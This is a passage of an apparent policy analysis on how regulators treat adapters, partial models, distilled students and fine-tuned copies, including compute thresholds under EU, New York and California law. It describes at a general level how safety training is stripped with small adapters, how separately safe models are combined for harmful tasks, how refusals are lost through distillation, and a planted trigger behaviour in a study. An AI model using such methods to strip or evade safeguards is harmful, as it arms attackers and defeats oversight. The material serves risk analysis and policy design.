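Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but objects that someone could still order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The new reporting duty only partly addresses this, because pieces that trigger no alarm go unreported. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move toward that. Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate, although Hopkins (2026),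 in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for access to the American market may lead them to adopt screening too.

### Three kinds of partial model

AI developers also release parts, and these differ in how they relate to the whole.

A developer may train a family of models in several sizes by similar methods, then publish a small one and withhold a large one. The small one is a complete, working model, and nobody can build the large one by joining copies of it. The small model may still be hazardous alone, or it may help an attacker reach the large model's capabilities, for instance by letting them practise jailbreaks that also work on the large one.

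An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how an existing model, the base, behaves. In the common method called LoRA, the developer leaves a layer's table of weights W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If the base model's weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The adapter cannot run without the base model, and it would fall far below a threshold based on size or training compute. Yet Lermen and colleagues used this kind of adapter to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat.

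A step-limited model helps with only one stage of a hazardous process, such as finding flaws in software but not exploiting them. Its importance depends on how hard that stage was before. In a hypothetical five-stage attack, an attacker succeeds at four stages 80% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time, so the whole attack works about 2% of the time. A model that raises only the fifth stage to 80% brings the total to 33%. If all five stages had already been at 80%, a model that made one of them certain would raise the total only from 33% to 41%. A regulator therefore needs to know which stage is the bottleneck, which cannot be determined from a score for the model's average ability.

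### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published two intermediate sizes over the following months and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

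The weights OpenAI published were for the small version, which was a poor substitute for the large one. But OpenAI had also described its method, which made the large model much easier to reproduce. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own replica of the full-size model. Withholding the large model's weights had delayed others by about six months.

A delay can be worthwhile if the developer uses it. Staged release let OpenAI look for misuse of each model size before publishing the next and stop at any point, although it could not take back a size already published. Staging therefore works best when the sizes differ enough that harm from a small model gives warning before the dangerous one is released, and when misuse is visible. People can find spam by looking for it, but someone planning a biological attack would try to hide the evidence.

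### Models that are safe separately

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can succeed at harmful tasks far more often by combining models that are each safe when tested separately than by using either model alone.

Testing each AI model by itself is like screening each DNA order by itself. It can find a model that is hazardous alone, but a pass does not establish that the model is safe to release. Controlling every model that could contribute to a harmful combination would be too broad, because almost any capable model could, and so could a search engine or a textbook. The formula with E gives a narrower rule, under which a model needs the original's controls if adding it takes the best available combination from below T to above it. Replacing a model in an existing combination with an equally good one leaves the total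 unchanged.

Besides attacking their own model, developers would have to give testers the strongest public models and let them divide the task among the models however they liked. The result would go out of date faster than that of an ordinary test, since E grows with every open-weight release.

### An adapter that is harmless without its base

Suppose a base model with published weights scores 5% on a test of hazardous capability, T is 20%, and someone publishes an adapter that raises the score to 35%. Because anyone can download the base, the publisher has a weak defence in saying, truthfully, that the adapter does nothing by itself. The base belongs in E, so the regulator should test the two together, and the pair is above the threshold.

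How much controlling the adapter would achieve depends on what it cost to make. If it only removes refusals, and anyone could train another for $200, the base model was already unsafe under any reasonable k. Controlling the adapter would then protect the public only from attackers who can download a file but cannot spend $200 and follow instructions. Such attackers exist, and there may be many, but exempting the base model was the larger mistake.

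By contrast, an adapter that supplies scarce knowledge should face the same controls as the original, however small the file. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that good training text is the main obstacle to restoring a filtered model, an adapter trained on such text would spare everyone who has the base model the hardest part of the work.

If the base runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders can't use a published adapter, and lighter controls may suffice. But the adapter stays in circulation, so if the developer later wants to publish the base, it should first have to test the base with every relevant adapter already available, which by then are part of E.

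This rule would be tolerable for honest users because an adapter is made for a particular base, so its publisher has one obvious pair to test. A regulator could spare most publishers even that test by exempting adapters trained on clearly harmless material, provided the base keeps its safeguards under ordinary fine-tuning.

### Two partial models from different developers

Suppose one developer's model helps with the first three stages of a five-stage attack and another developer's model helps with the last two. An attacker without help has a 10% chance of success at each stage, and each model raises that chance to 80% at the stages it covers.

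| Models available | Calculation | Chance that the whole attack works |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | 0.8³ × 0.1² | About 0.5% |
| Second model only | 0.1³ × 0.8² | Less than 0.1% |
| Both | 0.8⁵ | About 33% |

With T at 20%, each model alone is well below the threshold, but the pair exceeds it. This can happen even if the two developers have never heard of each other.

If the first model's weights are already public, the burden should fall on the second developer, because the second release is the only one anybody can still prevent. The second developer can also download the first model and test the two together, which the first developer could not do. This may seem unfair, since both developers contributed equally to the danger, and it rewards whoever publishes first. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by accepting a partial remedy, such as offering the second model only through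 the developer's servers.

When both models are hosted, the developers can still change their controls, but each sees only half of the attack. This is the split-order problem again, but sharing information is harder here. A DNA supplier can share a suspicious sequence, whereas a request for an AI model's help with one stage may look exactly like ordinary work. Companies could fairly easily share details of accounts they have already banned for misuse. But pooling every customer's harmless-looking requests would seriously intrude on privacy, and most of the activity it flagged would be innocent.

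Testing every pair is not practical either, since fifty models make 1,225 pairs, not counting groups of three. A developer could reasonably limit its tests to the few available models that are strongest at the stages where its own is weak.

Two developers who are about to release at the same time still cannot test each other's models. Only a regulator that hears from both could foresee the problem. It could ask each developer of an otherwise exempt model to report, before release, which stages of a listed hazardous process the model performs well. Such a report is far less burdensome than a licence, and the regulator could then ask for a joint test of the rare pairs that together seem to cover the whole process.

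## How much hazardous capability a distilled model inherits

Developers often make the smaller models in a family by distilling a larger one. The distilled model is a complete model with its own weights, so a regulator cannot treat it as a piece of the original or as a copy. How much of the original's hazardous capability it inherits depends largely on the kind of output it is trained on and on what it had learned before distillation.

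### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary before picking one. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Ordinary text would show the student only "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are more plausible, so the student can learn more from each example.

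The usual training objective, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised in 2015, uses both kinds of information:

L = (1 − a) × CE(y, s) + a × τ² × KL(t ‖ s)

Training adjusts the student's weights to make L as small as possible. The cross-entropy CE(y, s), which is also used in ordinary training, is small when the student's probabilities s favour the correct token y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(t ‖ s) is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, t, and grows as the two differ more. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the student follows the teacher rather than the text.

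The developer computes both sets of probabilities in the KL term at a "temperature" τ. A temperature above 1 flattens them, so that unlikely tokens count for more. At τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities for the three cities become about 69%, 21% and 10%. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal from flattened probabilities.

The temperature also affects what else the student inherits. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) found that at the temperature that gave the best accuracy, the student inherited nothing specific to the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that they gave little information beyond the correct label. The paper tested small network-traffic classifiers, so the result may not hold for language models.

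A developer can see the probabilities its own models assign to their outputs, but an outsider who uses a model through a service may see only text. The outsider can still fine-tune a student on the teacher's written answers to many prompts. Reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its intermediate steps before answering, also show the student how to reach an answer, which matters most for long problems.

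*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's behaviour students pick up from its text alone. The teacher had a planted behaviour of refusing any request that contained a trigger. Qwen students refused such requests 95% of the time when they learned from both the teacher's text and its probabilities, 62% when they learned from the text alone, and about 10% when they had no teacher. In a test with Llama models, text alone closed about half of the gap between students with no teacher and students that had both text and probabilities, a smaller share than with Qwen.

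Some Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher learned the planted behaviour from 150 examples in their training data almost as well as they did with a teacher's help. A student may therefore resemble its teacher only because it learned from the same data.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization and pruning also produce smaller models, but they compress the original's own weights. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 can shrink a model with 70 billion parameters from about 140 gigabytes to 35. Pruning deletes the weights or whole layers that seem to contribute least to the output.

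A compressed model starts with all of the original's capabilities, so a regulator should assume that the hazardous ones have survived until tests show otherwise. Severe compression damages a model, but there is no reason to expect the damage to fall on hazardous subjects in particular. Compression can even increase expected harm, because more people can run a model that fits on a cheaper machine. A regulator should test a distilled model without assuming that it has the hazardous capability, because its weights may never have held it.

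### How close students come to their teachers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six students. It made the students by fine-tuning existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them with reasoning traces. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives these percentages of correct answers for the teacher and three of the students:

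| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (hard competition maths) | MATH-500 (easier competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter student is about 5% of its teacher's size and gets 91% of the teacher's score on the harder maths test. The smallest student gets 86% of the teacher's score on the easier maths test but only 36% on the harder one. On the science test, where guessing scores 25%, the smallest student has less than a fifth of the teacher's margin over chance. A claim that a student has "half the capability" of its teacher therefore means little if the test isn't specified.

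The distillation took little compute compared with the students' earlier training. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice (both are my own illustrative assumptions, and probably generous), the total would be 16 billion tokens.

 Alibaba reports pretraining the 32-billion base model on 18 trillion tokens, so distillation would have added less than 0.1% to the amount of text.

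Students can also learn from records of a teacher using tools. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on records of Claude repairing software. The student used every kind of action its teacher used, but shared only about a fifth of the teacher's patterns of tool use. Its successful attempts were barely closer to the teacher's than its failed ones were (20.4% against 19.3%), so a student can apparently solve problems without closely following its teacher's procedure.

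There is much less evidence on hazardous capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no scores, and it has a commercial interest in stopping others from distilling its models.

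The claim is still plausible, because a student model already trained on a lot of biology may need only better reasoning to make use of it. If so, a developer cannot make the student safe just by removing hazardous questions from the distillation data. A student whose pretraining left out biology would presumably gain less, at least until someone gave it the missing documents.

### Whether safeguards pass to the student

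A student model can learn the teacher's refusals, because they are part of the teacher's own behaviour, but it does not inherit a safety classifier that runs alongside the teacher.

*Imprinting* (2026) compared students distilled from harm-avoiding, harm-accepting and unmodified teachers. With Qwen3-32B teachers, training meant to teach a task also changed how the students treated harm. In all three student models, students of the harm-avoiding teacher were significantly more harm-avoiding than students of the unmodified teacher, and students of the harm-accepting teacher were significantly less so. The students also improved on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. However, the distilled versions of Granite-4.1-8B hardly differed from one another.

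This complicates Anthropic's position. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that models built by unauthorised distillation were unlikely to retain its safeguards, and by September it was saying flatly that its robust safeguards do not transfer. The later claim is true of classifiers but too strong for refusals in general. It may still hold in the cases Anthropic has in mind, because someone who collects answers about coding will collect few refusals and can delete those. Fine-tuning may also weaken any safety training the student already had, just as training on harmless encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

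*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) offers a general explanation but no measurements. Distillation trains a student model to produce outputs similar to the teacher's, not to reproduce the conditions that kept the teacher under control. The more a teacher's safety depends on external filters, the more easily a student can acquire its capabilities without its safeguards.

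A weaker student can be more dangerous in use than its teacher if it refuses fewer hazardous requests. In an invented example, a teacher refuses 95% of hazardous requests and succeeds at 40% of those it attempts, while its student refuses 10% and succeeds at 25%. The teacher then completes 2% of the hazardous requests it receives, and the student completes 22.5%. An attacker who can jailbreak the teacher will still prefer it, so the student mainly adds to the danger from people with less skill or patience.

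Adding refusals to the student after distillation may reduce its usefulness more than adding them reduced the teacher's. In the theoretical model of *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026), the trade-off between answering ordinary requests and refusing hazardous ones depends on how well an AI model can tell them apart. If a small student is worse at this than its teacher, its developer has to accept more refusals of ordinary requests or more answers to hazardous ones.

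### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation can also fail to pass on a hazardous capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for hazardous knowledge. They trained another model on English alone and used it as the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

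Both students learned to match the English-only teacher almost perfectly, even on Korean text. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student regained the language quickly, while the student that began with random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never been trained on Korean. In the earlier notation, the two students were equal at k = 0 but far apart at a modest k, so a regulator who looked only at their outputs before fine-tuning could not have told which was safer.

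Developers rarely have such a clean teacher, so Lee and colleagues also tried models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. Distilling these into new models with random weights made the removal considerably harder to reverse, and in some cases nearly as durable as filtering the training data. How durable it was depended on the quality of the teacher. In a test that kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division, one unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted skills and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another method left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from it relearned the unwanted skills more easily.

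Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the model by distilling from the undamaged version:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale of the noise. A larger α makes the removal harder to reverse, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the removal as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data would, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

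UNDO's results were less impressive on a more realistic test. It slowed the relearning of biological and cyber knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model, but the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining.

The gain in durability comes from starting the student with random or damaged weights, so it does not extend to students like DeepSeek's, which began as fully pretrained models with whatever hazardous knowledge they had. A developer who wants credit for distilling an unlearned teacher should have to disclose whether the student started from random, damaged or pretrained weights.

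### Distillation by outsiders

American companies and agencies made many allegations of unauthorised distillation in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically, according to Just Security. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

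Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table combines Anthropic's counts from February and September, some as reported by Infobae.

| Company | Period | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
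| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

The US government made similar accusations in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation.

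Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that distillation is common in the industry and that the allegations were meant to hold back China's progress. His remark about the industry is fair, since Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*, OpenAI has also noted that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI used OpenAI's outputs in training. But neither point answers the allegations of fraud.

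Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, and that industry partners confirmed some of the identifications. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records. The government advisory supports the accusations, but the agencies may have relied partly on the accusers' data.

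The published accounts also differ. Engadget reports that the advisory accuses Moonshot of taking "significant" data from Claude Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. Infobae describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to an older model. The advisory and Anthropic's report could both be accurate if Anthropic left cases out, but neither confirms the other.

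Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how much capability the students gained, partly because some of the traffic had other uses. Anthropic alleges, for example, that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. To measure inheritance, someone would have to compare a student with an otherwise identical model trained without Claude's outputs, as *Inherited or Learned?* did on a small scale.

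The allegations weaken one argument for lighter controls on hosted models, which is that a developer can withdraw them. The developer cannot recall the answers that outsiders have already collected or the student models they have trained. Blocking collection is also difficult. Uren describes a grey market that resells American models in China, where some resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers. He expects American attempts to disrupt this market to have limited effect.

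### Size and training cost as signs of lower hazard

Size is useful for ranking models that a developer trained in the same way on the same data, since the smaller one will usually be weaker, but it does not show whether the smaller one is below a danger threshold. Size is a less reliable guide when comparing models from different families. In DeepSeek's paper, the 1.5-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the harder maths test, 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost on graduate-level science, 33.8% to 49.9%. "Smaller" is also ambiguous. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory but almost as much computing per token.

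Training cost is even easier to misread, because the figure reported for a student model can leave out the cost of training its teacher. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this figure excludes the training of R1, from which V3 had learned. The US agencies also object that it omits the true cost of data distilled from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

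Casper and colleagues would count the cost of training the developer's own teacher model, and of any outputs the developer bought from other companies, toward the cost of a distilled model. They would exempt open models that the developer obtained free from others, because anyone can already use those models and their costs are often impossible to trace. This exemption is reasonable for accounting, but a student of a powerful open-weight teacher could still appear to have cost little to develop. A company that obtained outputs through fraudulent accounts is also unlikely to report them.

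Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close part of this gap but could overstate the hazard of a student that learned only a narrow skill. The combined count is best used to decide which students need testing. The developer should then name the teacher, describe the outputs and the student's starting weights, and test the student with its refusals removed and with fine-tuning up to the budget k. A student that stays below the danger threshold in these tests can have lighter controls even if its teacher cannot. If the developer will not supply this information, a small parameter count or a low training bill does not justify exempting the student from the teacher's controls.

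## How AI laws treat distilled and modified models

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. Whether they cover a distilled or fine-tuned model therefore depends on which models' compute they count. The EU, New York and California handle this differently, and the United States briefly had an export control with its own threshold.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

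The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". To qualify, a model must be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Training compute is a proxy for both properties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria but can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The company responsible for the model, its "provider", must notify the Commission within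 two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it bears the burden of proof. It has to present actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also advises the provider to describe the model's design, size and training data. All the duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end, though the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

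The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a future model could exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be far less capable than the leading models. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Developers cannot rebut the classification by pointing to safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The developer of a filtered model would probably have little more success if the model remained among the most advanced in other subjects, because the classification applies to the whole model. That developer would have to seek lighter duties under the Code of Practice, which compares models one risk at a time.

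The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

### Later versions and other companies' changes

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this means the original provider's later development never creates a new model. A provider that fine-tunes its covered model, or uses unlearning to remove a hazardous subject, therefore still has a covered model.

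The status of a provider's own distilled models is less clear. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so they use "model" in a broad sense. But a student model that starts from random weights has its own pretraining run, which suggests that it is a new model. A quantized version is easier to treat as the same model because it has no pretraining run of its own.

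When another company modifies a model, it becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, one of two fixed values applies:

- About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original has systemic risk.
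- About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, for any other general-purpose model.

A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model meets the criterion takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the company's duties cover only the modification.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold for when modifiers become providers because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

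The one-third criterion is far too high to detect restoration. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered protein model with less than half a percent of its pretraining compute. A company that did the same to a language model would not become its provider by this criterion, though it might by the underlying test of a significant change in risk.

The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. For a model with published weights, that would mean testing before release whether small modifications can restore hazardous capabilities.

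### Which compute the EU counts for a student

Under the guidelines, the compute used to train a teacher does not count toward its student's total, but the compute used to run the teacher does if it produces training data that isn't public. This includes compute used for outputs the developer discards, so if a teacher generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer must also include the compute behind any existing weights it builds on, so a student that starts from a pretrained model has that model's total added to its own.

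The compute used to train the teacher, which is excluded from the student's count, is usually much larger than the compute used to generate the student's training data, which is included. For example, training a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing a trillion tokens for a student would add about 10^24 FLOP to the student's count, one-thirtieth of the teacher's training compute.

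### New York's distillation rule and its removal

New York briefly had a rule written specifically for students. The governor signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced models, on December 19, 2025. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model in two ways:

- A model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million.
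- A model made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, if the compute cost of the new model exceeds $5 million.

Under this rule, the teacher's compute was used only to decide whether the teacher was a frontier model, and was not added to the student's. If the teacher qualified, a much lower cost threshold applied to the student. A model distilled from that student would not have been covered, because its teacher had to qualify under the main definition.

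An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This in effect tested how much weaker the smaller model was than the larger one, so a much weaker model would not have counted, however dangerous it was.

Lawmakers agreed to an amendment that removed the distillation rule and the $100 million condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird had given March 19, 2026, as the original version's effective date. If that was correct, the distillation rule was in force for at most eight days.

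Removing the $100 million condition widened the law slightly. With the condition in place, falling compute prices would eventually have exempted models trained with well over 10^26 FLOP, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out about a similar condition in a California bill. The amendment closed that gap, but whether the law covered a student model still depended on the student's own compute.

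### How California and New York count fine-tuning

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the law applies only if the model is a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

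New York's amended definition follows California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the compute total includes the original training run and any later modifications to a preceding foundation model. Modifications have no minimum size, so a developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25 would cross the threshold.

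Taken literally, this way of counting also covers models with very small changes. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it for $200, the new model's total is still above 10^26 FLOP. The start-up might then be a "frontier developer", although regulators may not read the law this way. In both states, the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, a category that requires annual revenue above $500 million.

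An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was vetoed by the governor in 2024. Its final version would have made a fine-tuned copy of a covered model a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Copies with less fine-tuning would have been "derivatives" of the original. A version from May 2024 would also have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That rule could have covered a strong student regardless of its teacher, but the legislature replaced it with a cost condition after developers and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation.

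### The export control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, published the *AI Diffusion Rule* in January 2025. The rule created a control classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

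The control did not apply to published weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also did not apply to a private model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This second exemption depends on how a private model compares with what is already public, so its threshold rises as open-weight models improve. The Code of Practice's exemption from security duties works similarly.

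BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, which had a compliance date of May 15, 2025. A wider rule on access to advanced chips formally rescinds it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19, 2026, as the wider rule's effective date. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

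### One teacher, one student and one fine-tuned copy

Suppose three companies each produce a general-purpose language model. The first trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The second trains a student model from random weights with 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate its training data. The third fine-tunes a copy of the teacher with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Teacher | Student | Fine-tuned copy |
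|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | General-purpose model, no presumption | No new provider, because the change is 17% of the original's compute |
| RAISE Act as signed | Below 10^26 | Not covered, because the teacher isn't | Below 10^26 |
| RAISE Act as amended; SB 53 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26, with a total of 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 4E091 (rescinded) | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 |

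In the EU, the fine-tuned copy's status depends on whether the third company can learn or estimate the teacher's compute. If it can, its threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the company is well below that. If it can't, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and the same work makes the company the provider of a systemic-risk model. This gives companies a reason to obtain an estimate, but it also means two identical copies could have different legal status.

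The American rules begin to apply if every figure is ten times larger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million. At that rate the student, now at 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $10 million. New York's law as signed would have covered both the teacher and a student of similar capability. As amended, it covers the teacher and the fine-tuned copy but not the student, and California's law does the same. The teacher's compute does not seem to count toward the student's in either state, because a student trained from random weights doesn't modify a preceding model.

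In the EU, the larger student would be at exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies only above that figure, so one more batch of private data from the teacher would trigger it.

### The distillation loophole

Casper and colleagues had warned against this kind of accounting in early 2025, because they expect developers to move costs into whatever activities a law exempts. If the count omits the teacher model, a developer can do most of the expensive work on the teacher and report a small total for the model it sells.

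The EU has closed part of this loophole by counting the compute used to produce privately generated data, including discarded outputs, but it doesn't count the larger amount used to train the teacher. In the earlier example, the student's total includes the 10^24 FLOP spent generating a trillion tokens but not the 3 × 10^25 FLOP spent training the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a case in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, keeps it for internal use, and sells student models that fall below the threshold. This may work in the EU, because the AI Act's definition of a provider requires placing a model on the market. It works less well in New York, where anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, whether or not the model is for sale. The company would still have duties there, but its student models would not be frontier models.

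Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a developer's own teacher models but exempt other people's free open models. To prevent a company from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the compute already used, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months.

They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that making a model safer never brings its developer closer to a threshold. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check.

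Pistillo and Villalobos offer two other remedies. One would apply the full duties to every student of a teacher above the threshold. The other would lower the threshold for students by a factor of up to ten, on the grounds that distillation can reduce compute by about that factor. In the original example, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would then count as if it had used 10^25.

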